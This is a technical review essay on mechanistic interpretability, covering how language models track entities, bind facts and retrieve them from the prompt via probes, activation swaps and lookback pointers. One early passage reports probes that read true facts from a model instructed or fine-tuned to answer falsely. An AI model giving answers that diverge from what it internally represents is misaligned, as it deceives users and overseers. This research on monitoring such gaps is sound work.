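The first evidence seemed to favour a running record. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, trained linear probes on BART and T5, two older transformers. In one of their datasets, each text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The probes were trained to predict a beaker's final contents from the model's representations of the words that introduced it at the start. With T5, the probe got 75.5% of beakers completely right, but assuming that no beaker changes gets 62.7% right. The gap is clearer for whole texts. The probe got every beaker right in 14.3% of them, while the no-change guess never did.

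Li and colleagues also intervened on the vectors. They took one text that ends by emptying the first beaker and another that ends by emptying the second, and copied the second beaker's vectors from the second text into the first. The mixture corresponds to no real text, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 then generated made sense if both beakers were empty. With the two original texts' unmixed vectors, the figures were 37.9% and 29.1%.

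These results don't carry over directly to current models. BART and T5 read their input with an encoder, which has no causal masking, so the vector at "first beaker" can draw on an instruction several sentences later. In a causal model, that vector depends only on the text up to that point, which includes none of the instructions. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) also gave an early sign that probes were overrating the models. It judged models by their predictions instead, and concluded that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it.

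Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, studied Tulu 2 13B, a causal model that is an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. The facts in their texts never change. Each text gives six facts: the country, occupation and favourite food of each of two people.

In "Greg lives in Peru", the vector at "Greg" can't contain the country because "Peru" comes later, so the method combines two vectors for each fact. Linear probes at layer 20 of 40 pick out the tokens that stand for a name, a country, an occupation or a food. For each attribute, the method then chooses the name whose layer-15 vector is most similar to the attribute's, comparing only 50 of the 5,120 dimensions. These 50 dimensions indicate which words belong together. When Feng and colleagues swapped the values in these dimensions between two names, the model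 swapped the two people's attributes in its answers.

The probes were trained only on template sentences, then tested on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. The table compares the probes with asking the model about each fact. The score is the number of facts that appear in both the predicted and true sets, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Test texts | Asking the model | Probes |
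|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories after the instruction "Always answer the opposite." | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish stories, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Replacing the 50 dimensions with random ones lowered the score on template sentences from 0.99 to 0.33, which is what a method gets if it assigns half of the attributes to the wrong person. On ordinary stories, the probes scored 0.55 on a stricter measure that requires all six facts to be right, while questioning the model scored 0.93.

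Feng and colleagues take the second and fourth rows as evidence that a model can represent its prompt faithfully while answering unfaithfully. The result for the "opposite" instruction is not very surprising, since a model needs the true answer to give its opposite. The fine-tuned model is a better test because fine-tuning changed the weights and could have damaged the representation of the facts. It did so to some extent, as the share of texts with all six facts right fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

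In a third test, the text gave the gender and occupation of two people, sometimes against stereotype, as with a female CEO. The probes and the model's answers were both wrong more often on the counter-stereotypical texts, though the probes were less biased. The stereotype had therefore affected how the model linked the words before it was asked about them. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a newer method that does better than these probes on such texts. The original probes also have trouble with more than two people. With three, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third.

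### Seven boxes and a question

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether causal models update their record of a changing situation, using a task with seven boxes. The prompt first states what is in each box ("The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1"), then gives up to 12 operations of three types, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to continue with the peach, the watch and the apple.

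Tang and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer on the vector at the final "the", the answer position. One set of probes predicted the location of each of 100 possible objects (one of the seven boxes, or none). Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box that the prompt asks about. They scored the probes only on the objects mentioned in the prompt, because most of the 100 never appear in a given prompt.

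In CodeLlama-13B, probe accuracy for all boxes stayed below 0.3 at every layer (chance is about 0.12). For the queried box, it came close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Other probes easily identified which objects the prompt had mentioned, so the vector includes some information about the whole scene, but not sorted by box. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the information it needs once the prompt specifies which box the question is about, rather than building up the state of every box as it reads.

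The score of 0.9 overstates how well the probes for the queried box work. Most mentioned objects are in other boxes, so a probe that always answered "no" would score well above 0.5. The appendix gives more informative figures: the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and when they placed an object there, they were right 57% of the time. The probes clearly detect some information about the box's contents, but they are far from recovering a complete list.

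Tang and colleagues also took readings at the full stop after the last operation, and these were no better than the readings at "the". The full stop would be a more natural place for a running record, since the question could still be about any box. By the time the model reaches "the", the prompt has named the box, and information about the other six is useless.

The model could also spread its record over the text. The number in "Put the watch into Box 1" comes after everything that has happened to Box 1 so far, so its vector could hold the box's current contents. Probes at these numbers were 88% accurate, almost the same as at "the", but they found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they placed there were actually there. This evidence is weaker because Tang and colleagues probed only the last layer at these positions, and the contents could have been readable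 in earlier layers.

### No sign of step-by-step updating in the layers

A model without a running record could still apply the operations in order at the answer position, one in an early layer and the next in a later one. The box's contents before the last operation should then become readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues trained probes for each earlier state, using prompts that the model had answered correctly. Earlier states were readable at about the same depth as the final one, though less accurately, so the probes showed no such order. Some trace of the earlier states is expected, because consecutive states differ by only one operation and share most of their objects.

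Other researchers had fine-tuned small models to combine permutations, and those models did work through them layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect the box task doesn't require this because each operation names its object. The model can look up "watch" in the text without computing what the box held at an intermediate stage.

It is uncertain how far this applies to more capable models, because CodeLlama-13B is bad at the task. Excluding empty boxes, it listed the right contents in only 12.6% of cases after one operation on the queried box, and in 2.4% after seven. A model that mostly fails to track the boxes is unlikely to have a good record of them. Probes of Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern, and that model can do the task fairly well when the prompt includes two worked examples, with 91.3% accuracy after one operation. But the probing used prompts without examples, on which the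 model scored 28.8%, including empty boxes.

### How "put" and "remove" work

Tang and colleagues then traced how CodeLlama finds the contents of a box, using a form of activation patching that follows the effect of one attention head on later ones. They found four groups of heads and labeled them with letters in the reverse of the order in which they act. Suppose the prompt says that the peach is in Box 1 and ends by asking about Box 1.

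- Group D works in early layers at the box number in the sentence about the peach. It attends to that sentence and picks up the position of "peach".
- Group C works in middle layers at the box number in the question. It attends to the earlier mention of the same number and collects the position from there.
- Group B, also in middle layers, brings the position to the final "the".
- Group A works at "the" in later layers. It uses the position to attend to "peach" and raises the score of that word.

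Most of this chain carries a pointer to the object, and the word itself arrives only at the end. Earlier work had described the same kind of chain for facts that don't change. An object that a "put" sentence adds takes a similar route through partly different heads, especially in groups C and D, but the D heads for one kind of sentence could largely replace those for the other. The model can therefore fetch the peach and the watch from separate sentences at the end, without ever having to merge them into a single list.

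Removal is harder to fit into this scheme, because the model has to avoid an object that is still in the text. Tang and colleagues compared each object's score at the answer position with and without a "remove" sentence in the prompt. Unexpectedly, the sentence raised the scores of most mentioned objects. The removed object gained much less than the others and so fell in the ranking. This also happened, more weakly, when the question was about a different box from the one the object was removed from. The model seems to suppress the object everywhere, which works in the standard task because there is only one of each object.

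Tang and colleagues used another set of probes to look for the source of the suppression. For each pair of object and box, the probes classified the object as "not there", "there" or "removed". They detected removals from the object's token in the "remove" sentence and from the box number's token, best at around layers 5 to 10. Tang and colleagues then erased the directions these probes relied on, one layer at a time. Erasing them at the object's token in early layers brought the removed object back into the model's predictions, but erasing them at the box number did not.

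This is an unusually clear case of information that can be read from a model's vectors but that the model does not use. The vector at the box number encodes which object was removed from which box. A model that used this information could handle removals correctly, but this one relies on a tag attached only to the object.

If that is right, the model should fail whenever the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three such situations and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out.

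| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt removes an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the prompt removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The prompt removes an object and later puts it into a box again | 62% | 1% |

Both models failed often in the first two situations. The first is a little ambiguous, since a reader told to remove the hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3 might assume that the writer mixed up the numbers. The second, in which two boxes each hold a pill, doesn't have this ambiguity. Erasing the tag at the best layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in these two situations, which is good evidence that the tag caused them. In the third situation, erasing the tag helped CodeLlama in only 24% of cases. The larger model almost never failed there, so it must have some way to account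 for the order of operations that a permanent tag on the object doesn't explain.

A probe read the tag from a sentence's box number less accurately when the sentence came later in a chain of operations. Causal masking prevents later text from changing these tags, so they must have been weaker, or harder for the probe to read, when the model computed them.

### Why these findings are compatible

Feng and colleagues write that language models often encode a faithful model of the world, while Tang and colleagues write that language models don't build up world states as they read. But I don't think their experiments conflict.

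The researchers probed different positions and looked for different things. The encoders that Li and colleagues studied can use later instructions to revise the vector at a beaker's first mention, which a causal model cannot do. Feng and colleagues studied facts that never change, and read them from the words that state them, one pair of words at a time. The heads in the box task depend on similar local entries. Tang and colleagues looked for a single vector that combines these entries into an up-to-date account of all the boxes, and did not find one.

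On this reading, a causal model keeps the facts from each sentence of the prompt at that sentence's positions and, when a question requires it, works out which are still true. Running the propositional probes on the box task would test this directly. If it is correct, then after the apple moves from Box 0 to Box 1, the probes should decode both that the apple is in Box 0 and that it is in Box 1.

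### Word meanings that exist only in the prompt

A prompt can also give a familiar word a new role without stating it. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave Llama 3.1 8B only the resulting sequence of words. Any neighbour of the last word is a correct continuation.

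For each word, they averaged the vectors from its occurrences in the latest 50 tokens, and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk grew longer, the averages came to form the grid, most clearly in the upper layers. In another test the words formed a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. Their vectors were still close in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but far apart by layer 26. Each new "apple" is a new position with more of the walk before it, so these changes can occur without the model revising old vectors.

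A word's new role doesn't always displace its old meaning. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a ring in scrambled order, the normal weekly order still appeared in the two main directions, and the scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the scrambled order. Examining only the two main directions would have missed the information the model was using.

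Park and colleagues measured the rearrangement with Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words. It is low when neighbours on the grid are also close together in the model. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which suggests that the structure forms before the model predicts well.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the structure affects the model's predictions. They shifted the last word's vector along the main directions to where another word's vectors lay. When they used three directions, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word in 68% of cases on the grid, compared with 16% after a random shift. They describe the structure as having "some" causal role but not as a full explanation.

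Copying from the previous token could produce part of the same pattern, even if the model had not worked out any layout. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours on the grid. An attention head that copies from the previous token would therefore mix neighbouring words into one another's vectors and bring their averages closer together. The shift experiment shows that the directions affect the model's prediction of the next word, but not that the model has a map it could use for anything else.

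### Encoded in the vectors, but not available for a new task

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation "inert" for a given prompt if it is readable but the model doesn't use it, and "deployable" if the model does. They ran Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 13B, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

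They first confirmed that the words' vectors come to match the layout, though in some cases the match appeared early and then degraded. One of their measures was Dirichlet energy, which is lower when the match is better. They divided it by the total for all pairs of words so that shrinking every distance equally would not change the result. The other was distance correlation, which is higher when words that are many steps apart in the layout also have vectors that are far apart.

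In their first experiment, Lepori and colleagues had the models name a valid next word either immediately or after a short delay. For immediate prediction, they put the walk at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. For delayed prediction, they put the walk in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models were reliable when continuing the walk but struggled after the delay. Yet both measures were about equally good in the two conditions, and slightly better in the delayed one. Longer walks did not help.

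The delay therefore did not damage the vectors in the walk, but it may have disrupted a shortcut simpler than a map. A model can continue the walk by copying whatever followed the current word earlier, using the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described. This is harder after the formatting tokens because the current word is no longer the last token.

The second experiment is harder to pass by copying. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and the model must then give the partner of a new word. The best results were about 40%, on the four-by-four grid with one-step and two-step rules.

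Even 40% may overstate what the models could do. Under a one-step rule, the right answer always appears next to the given word somewhere in the walk. Choosing at random among a word's observed neighbours would be right about 33% of the time on the small grid and 53% on the short line. That strategy fails under the two-step rule, but a model might be able to eliminate words already used in the examples. The prompt's six examples use 12 of the 16 words, because every starting word is in the top half of the grid and every partner is in the bottom half. The question uses another word, which leaves three candidates, so guessing among them would also be right a third of the time.

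Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models had trouble with the rule itself by listing each word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models passed 75% on the small grid. The models could therefore often infer the rule when the prompt stated the layout, but had much more trouble when they had to infer the layout from the walk.

When the same words appeared again in the examples of the rule, their vectors matched the grid less well than they had during the walk. This suggests that the models failed partly because the layout was represented less well at the new occurrences, where they needed it. The vectors in the walk itself didn't change. "Inert" covers both this problem and a failure to use a good representation, and the experiments don't separate the two.

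Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better on some versions of the task. Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. These models all date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. Some of the tested models had fair success with one-step and two-step rules on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt stated the grid outright, both Gemini models scored close to 100%. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size.

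Written reasoning could help because it lets a model state the layout in words, which the model can then look up like any other stated fact when it processes later tokens. The evidence is mixed. Cutting Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to 128 tokens often lowered its performance, but Flash sometimes did much better with no written reasoning.

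## Swapping activations: where a fact is held and when it reaches the answer

A probe can find the dog's name in a vector that plays no part in the answer. Swapping vectors between two runs avoids this problem because a swap counts as evidence only if it changes the model's output. Jumle swapped vectors between the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and the same prompt with "Rocky" in place of "Pepper". Both prompts ended with the start of a reply, "Your dog's name is", so that the next token would be the name.

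Jumle copied the vector at one position from the Pepper run into the Rocky run, in one layer or in five neighbouring layers, and let the Rocky run continue. The score is the share of the difference between the two runs that the swap restores:

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{swap}} - D_{\text{Rocky}}}{D_{\text{Pepper}} - D_{\text{Rocky}}}, \qquad D = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Pepper}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rocky}).$$

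A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a score of 1 means the Rocky run now favours "Pepper" as strongly as the real Pepper run does.

Swapping the vector at the name's position scored 1.00 up to the late layers in both models that Jumle tested. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the score fell only in the last few. In Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24, it dropped sharply at layer 19. Swapping the vector at the question's "dog" scored 0.00 in every layer of both models, and swapping it at the reply's "dog" never scored above 0.03.

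The architecture guarantees the high score in the first layers, because the prompts differ only at the name and swapping its embedding turns one run into the other. The scores in the late layers are more informative. By layer 17, for example, every later position has had many layers in which to copy "Rocky". If those copies determined the answer, a swap at the name's own position would no longer change it. The swap still did, so whatever the later positions had copied by then made little difference.

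The zero at "dog" rules out a route in which the model copies the name to "dog" in the question and then from there to the answer position. But it doesn't show that "dog" is irrelevant. Both prompts are about a dog whose name is in the first sentence, so if the vector at "dog" held a reference to that place in the text, the reference would be the same in both runs and swapping it would change nothing. Jumle mentions this possibility, and testing it requires a different pair of prompts.

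### Relay tokens

Jumle also blocked attention from the answer position in Qwen2.5-1.5B, in windows of five layers. Blocking attention to "Pepper" reduced the advantage that the fact gives the right name only in the last window, layers 23 to 27, where it removed 0.59 of that advantage (95% interval 0.41 to 0.81). Blocking attention to the question's "dog" did not reduce the advantage in any window.

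Jumle attributes the rest to relay tokens, which sit between the fact and the answer, copy information from the fact and pass it on. For example, the question mark might attend to "Pepper" in one layer, and the answer position might attend to the question mark a few layers later. This two-step route stays open when the direct connection is cut. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) calls all the indirect routes between two tokens their "runway". It points out that the later token has little control over what arrives this way, because it can attend more or less to a relay token but cannot select only part of the information in that token's vector.

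*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) measured relaying within single words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces. Corrupting the vectors at the middle pieces weakened the model's representation of the whole word at the last piece. In five-piece words, each middle piece mattered only in a window of two or three layers. This window was about one layer deeper for each successive piece, as expected if information passes along the word.

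Jumle did not identify the relay tokens in the Pepper prompt, and the remaining 41% has another possible explanation. The answer position might have read "Pepper" directly in an earlier layer, such as layer 20, and kept it. Blocking only that earlier window would then have no effect, because the last window could supply the name again. Blocking the direct connection in all layers at once would distinguish the two explanations. If relay tokens are responsible, they must receive the name late, because swaps at "Pepper" keep their full effect until then.

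He et al. tested the tokens between the name and the answer position on a larger scale, with 100 names in five prompt templates and Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They prevented all of these tokens from attending to the name but left the answer position's attention intact. Almost half of the model's answers then referred to the right person but used another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell".

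The damage was worse in two templates, where the model frequently gave a wrong name or none. Its late layers also attended much less to the right name. When He and colleagues restored this attention to its normal level, almost all answers referred to the right person again. They conclude that tokens in between mostly guide attention to the name rather than store it. However, accurate descriptions closely associated with the person, such as "a physicist" for Einstein, sometimes held enough information to recover the name.

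A token can therefore help without carrying the fact. Guidance could account for some of Jumle's 41%, but only if the answer position had already read "Pepper" directly, before the block began at layer 23.

The two studies agree on the depth. In Qwen3-8B, blocking attention to the name in the first half of the layers caused few or no errors. The layers that mattered were in two groups, one just past the middle and one at the end. Between them, the layers around layer 24 contributed much less.

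### How much seven facts can show

Jumle's averages cover only seven facts. The swap scores were nearly identical across all seven, so the result is solid for these prompts, but the narrow intervals are weak evidence about facts in general. If one fact in five reached the answer by another route, a random sample of seven would include no such facts about 21% of the time ($0.8^7 \approx 0.21$). These seven also weren't a random sample. They were all short statements about the user, with no second dog whose name could be a competing answer. The experiment shows that a model can hold a fact at the fact's own position until late in the network and read it from there, but not how common this is.

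The small models are another reason for caution. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models a scrambled order of the weekdays and asked which day came after a given one. They replaced the vector at the day in the question with another day's vector. In Gemma 4 31B, a swap at middle depth always made the model name the day that followed the other day in the scrambled order. In the largest models, the swap kept working until about 70% of the way through the network. In models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, it worked only in early layers, and often with only one of the two orders (scrambled or normal).

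This does not contradict Jumle's finding of late reading in small models, since the weekday is an input to a further step, whereas the dog's name is the answer. But David and Fomin warn that a mechanism found in a large model can be absent from a smaller one of the same family, and there is no reason to expect inferences from small models to large ones to be safer.

### The lookback mechanism

With only one dog in the prompt, the model hardly has to choose which name to retrieve. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories that do require such a choice. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds and instructs the model to answer "unknown" if that character has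 no belief about it. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

Prakash and colleagues found that the model retrieves the drink by a procedure they call a lookback. It resembles the way a computer program follows a stored address to a location in memory, and has four parts:

1. The source is a piece of reference information that forms at an early token. Here it is an ordering ID, which marks a character, object or drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink.
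2. Attention copies the source to a later token, where it serves as an address. The same vector also contains a payload, the information that the model may need to retrieve.
3. Attention copies the source a second time, to the token that will do the retrieving. This copy is the pointer.
4. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. The two match, so the head attends to the token with the address and brings back the payload.

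The last step is ordinary attention, so the pointer and the address only need a large dot product after the head's query and key matrices transform them. The two vectors don't have to be identical.

The model answers a question about Bob's bottle with two lookbacks in a row. In the first, the binding lookback, the vector at "beer" has the address "first character, first object" and the payload "first drink". The question puts the pointer "first character, first object" at the final position. This pointer matches the address, so the model copies "first drink" to the final position. In the second, the answer lookback, "first drink" becomes the pointer. It matches another address at "beer", where the payload is the word "beer".

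A model with causal masking processes the story without access to the question that follows. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training therefore favours storing facts in a form the model can look up for many different questions, over working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

### Coffee, tea and beer

The strongest evidence for the pointer is a swap that makes the model output a word it would not have output in either run alone. In the story above, the right answer to a question about Carla's cup is coffee, the second drink. A second story puts Carla and her cup first, with tea, and Bob and his bottle second, with another new drink. The answer to the same question is now tea, the first drink.

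Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the final token, a colon, from the second run into the first. If this vector held the answer, the model should output "tea". If it held only a pointer to the first drink, the model should follow that pointer in the original story and output "beer".

When the swap was made in layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". When it was made after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The word "beer" does not occur in the second story, so the copied vector cannot have contained it, and the model must have retrieved it from the original story after the swap. The vector therefore changes from holding the pointer to holding the word between layers 52 and 56. A probe for the name of the drink at the colon in layer 45 might well find nothing, even though the model is only a few layers away from the correct answer.

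In a second experiment, Prakash and colleagues looked for the addresses. They reversed the order of the story's two sentences without changing the words, so that beer became the second drink. They then swapped the vectors at the drinks between the two versions, exchanging "beer" with "beer" and "coffee" with "coffee". This left each drink in place but changed its ordering ID. The model switched its answer to the other drink, most reliably for swaps in layers 33 to 38, so the vectors at the drinks hold addresses and payloads around that depth.

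Swapping the vectors at the sources, which are the characters and objects, changed the answer in layers 20 to 34, but only when the vectors at the drinks were held fixed. Otherwise, the address and the pointer both changed, still matched each other, and led to the original drink. A researcher who tried only the simpler swap could have wrongly concluded that the characters' positions held nothing important.

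In Llama-3-70B the whole sequence is therefore:

| Layers | Position | What the vectors hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects in the story | Their ordering IDs (the sources) |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | Addresses, and the drink's ordering ID as payload |
| 34–52 | Final token | Pointer to the right drink |
| After 56 | Final token | The word for the drink |

All the pairs come from stories that the model answers correctly, so the sequence describes only how it succeeds. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. In Qwen2.5-14B, they also found it in stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, Llama-3-70B had the pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59. However, the pointer occupied quite different directions in the vector on BigToM, and the researchers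 don't explain why. Stories with two or three drinks are also weak evidence of how a model selects among many similar facts, where an ordering ID may not be enough.

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) found the same order of events with pictures. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that takes images as well as text. Each image was a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the prompt asked for the letter inside a given shape, such as the star. The researchers replaced the vector at the colon before the answer with the one from another run. Up to layer 20, the swap left at least 99.6% of answers unchanged. In layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter that its own image showed in the panel the other run had selected. From layer 30 on, it gave the other run's letter in at least 95% of cases.

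They also traced how the pointer gets to the colon. A few heads in layers 15 to 21 identify the right panel at the word for the shape, such as "star". A second set of 16 heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, copies the pointer to the colon. When the researchers blocked those heads from attending to the text, only 7.8% of answers stayed correct, compared with 99.8% when they blocked the same number of random heads. In this model, the word "star" in the question is a relay token that carries a pointer rather than the letter. The question's "dog" in Jumle's prompt could also be a relay token, and Jumle's swap could not have detected this.

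### How lookbacks differ from induction heads

Induction heads also retrieve information from earlier in the text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes them as the simplest form of copying from context: if the current token appeared earlier, the head attends to the token that followed it and promotes that token as the next word. In the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues worked out, the head that copies C in the sequence A B C A B is an induction head.

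Both mechanisms first write information into vectors and then read it selectively. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes retrieval from context in the same way. An early stage applies one local rule at every position, such as tagging each token with its predecessor, and a later stage uses the tags to find the right token.

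Prakash and colleagues distinguish lookbacks from induction heads by the number of copies each needs. An induction head needs only one, the tag at C that identifies the preceding B. The second B needs no pointer because its own identity serves as the query. A lookback needs two copies of the source, because the colon after "Answer" doesn't identify which drink to fetch and the pointer has to come from elsewhere in the prompt.

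Induction heads could also answer the Pepper prompt. The reply begins "Your dog's name is", which repeats "dog's name is" from the first sentence, where the next token was "Pepper". A head that matches the repeated words would find the name without any ordering ID, so Jumle's swaps are compatible with either mechanism. This kind of matching would not work in the restaurant stories, because no drink in them follows a colon.

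It is less certain how much of ordinary copying depends on induction heads. Barez and colleagues report that removing induction heads from small models without feed-forward blocks damages in-context learning, and that these heads appear abruptly in training just as that ability improves. But a model does not need many of them. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate output component for copying copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, though they had 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

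### Another reading of the dip in the intermediate layers

These results support the view that the dip Ju and colleagues found in layers 20 to 39 of Llama 2 70B comes from late retrieval rather than forgetting. The probes read the question's last token, and the model may hold the password at the password's own position and not bring it to that token until around layer 40.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) studied stored knowledge in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts like "The capital of France is". In early and middle layers, replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "Japan" changed the answer to Tokyo in 90% to 100% of cases, while the same swap at the final token succeeded in about 2.4%. In late layers, the swap succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases at the final token and 2% to 4% at the country. Agarwal interprets this as the knowledge being present early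 but reaching the final token late.

At the final token, information about the kind of answer (a capital rather than a language) began to control the output 10 to 16 layers before information about the country did. So a middle-layer vector at that token can hold useful information without containing the answer.

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) used far longer prompts, of about 106,000 tokens. Each contained a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, and Qwen3-14B wrote out its reasoning before choosing codes. Swapping activations at the token where a code's first letter appears changed that letter only from layer 24 of 40 onward. The table compares the depth at which the vector at the answer position begins to determine the answer.

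| Study | Model | What the model has to produce | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | A drink from the story | After 56 of 80 | 70% |
| Gandikota and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | A letter from the image | 30 of 36 | 83% |
| Saha Roy | Qwen3-14B | The first letter of a diagnosis code | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Agarwal | Four models, 3B to 8B | A stored fact about a word in the prompt | 18 of 28 to 32 of 36 | 63% to 89% |

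The dip runs from 25% to 49% of the way through Llama 2 70B's layers, which is before the answer arrives in any of these experiments. None of the experiments used Llama 2 or passwords, and two did not ask the model to copy a fact from the prompt. Applying their results to the dip is therefore an inference across models and tasks, though they all support the same conclusion.

Prakash and colleagues also found that swapping activations can have no effect in the middle layers even when the model retains the information. Some of their stories state that one character can observe the other, which changes what the first one believes. Swapping the vectors of that sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the question and answer changed it after layer 31. Neither swap worked in between, but swapping both sets together changed the answer at every layer from 10 onwards.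 Between layers 24 and 31, the address was in one place and the pointer in another, so changing only one of them broke the match. Swapping one set at a time would have suggested that the information was missing for seven or eight layers.

Late retrieval doesn't fully explain the results in Ju and colleagues' table. When the prompt had no irrelevant passages, their probes could already decode part of the password at layers 30 to 34. A token that attends broadly to the prompt may pick up traces of the password when the prompt is about little else. Extra passages would dilute these traces and leave only the later, targeted retrieval. This is speculation, and the interference that Ju and colleagues proposed could produce a similar curve.

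Swapping activations between two versions of the original password prompts could decide the matter. The versions would be identical except for their passwords, which would have the same number of tokens. Each would contain a single relevant passage and zero to five irrelevant ones. At every layer, one would swap vectors between the versions, either at all the password tokens or at the last token of the question.

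If the model fetches the password late, swaps at the password should control the answer throughout layers 20 to 39, with or without irrelevant text, and swaps at the question's last token should have almost no effect in those layers. If the password has already reached the last token but irrelevant text hides it from a linear probe, swaps at that token should change the answer even where the probe fails. If neither swap works alone, that would suggest relay tokens, and the next step would be to swap the vectors at other words in the question, such as "password".

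### Replaying the average effect of a fact

Jumle ran the Pepper swaps to explain why another experiment had failed. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, can change a model's tone or attitude. In that experiment, Jumle tested whether it could also serve as a memory, so that a model could use a fact from an earlier conversation without having it in the prompt.

To store "My dog's name is Pepper", Jumle ran three ordinary follow-up messages with the fact in front of them and again without it. The stored shift for each message is the average difference between the two runs:

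$$\Delta = \sum_{t} w_t \left(h_t^{\text{with}} - h_t^{\text{without}}\right).$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the follow-up message. The weights $w_t$ add up to one and are larger where the model is less certain of the next token. In a later conversation on a similar topic, the software multiplied the shift by a strength $\alpha$ and added it back in three late layers.

The main measure was clean use, the share of replies that were coherent and correctly used the fact in a task, such as writing a birthday message to the user's sister. With the fact in the prompt, Qwen3.5-2B scored 96% and Qwen3.5-9B scored 98%. With the stored shift, their best scores at any strength were 15% and 12%, respectively. Doubling the strength from there made the models mention the fact more often, but 82% of replies became repetitive loops. When asked for the dog's name, the larger model produced "I Pepper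 Pepper Pepper" and continued that way.

About 98% of replies to unrelated prompts matched the unmodified model's token for token, so the memory's failure was not that it acted in the wrong conversations. The result also didn't depend on the original grader. Jumle had four other language models grade the replies again, and the finding held with all of them except a Llama model, which often marked replies as using a name that they didn't contain.

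Jumle applied the logit lens to the stored shift to see what it contained. The fact's word ranked in the top ten only from 83% of the network's depth onward in the 2-billion-parameter model, and from 87.5% in the larger one. Halfway up, its median rank was about 70,000 out of 248,000 tokens. The shift comes from the follow-up message, where the name appears only once the model is close to outputting it. In the swaps, the name was available at its own position from the start, so the two results are compatible. The lens is unreliable in earlier layers, so the poor ranks there don't prove that the shift contained nothing about the fact.

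Jumle's explanation is that the shift is a fixed average of something that attention recomputes for every question. With the fact in the prompt, a head adds roughly $A_{t6}\,W_O v_6$ to the vector at position $t$, where $v_6$ is the value at "Pepper" and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. The value is constant, but the attention weight $A_{t6}$ depends on the query at position $t$, so it can be large just before the name should appear in a reply and close to zero elsewhere. Averaging over positions replaces this changing weight with a constant.

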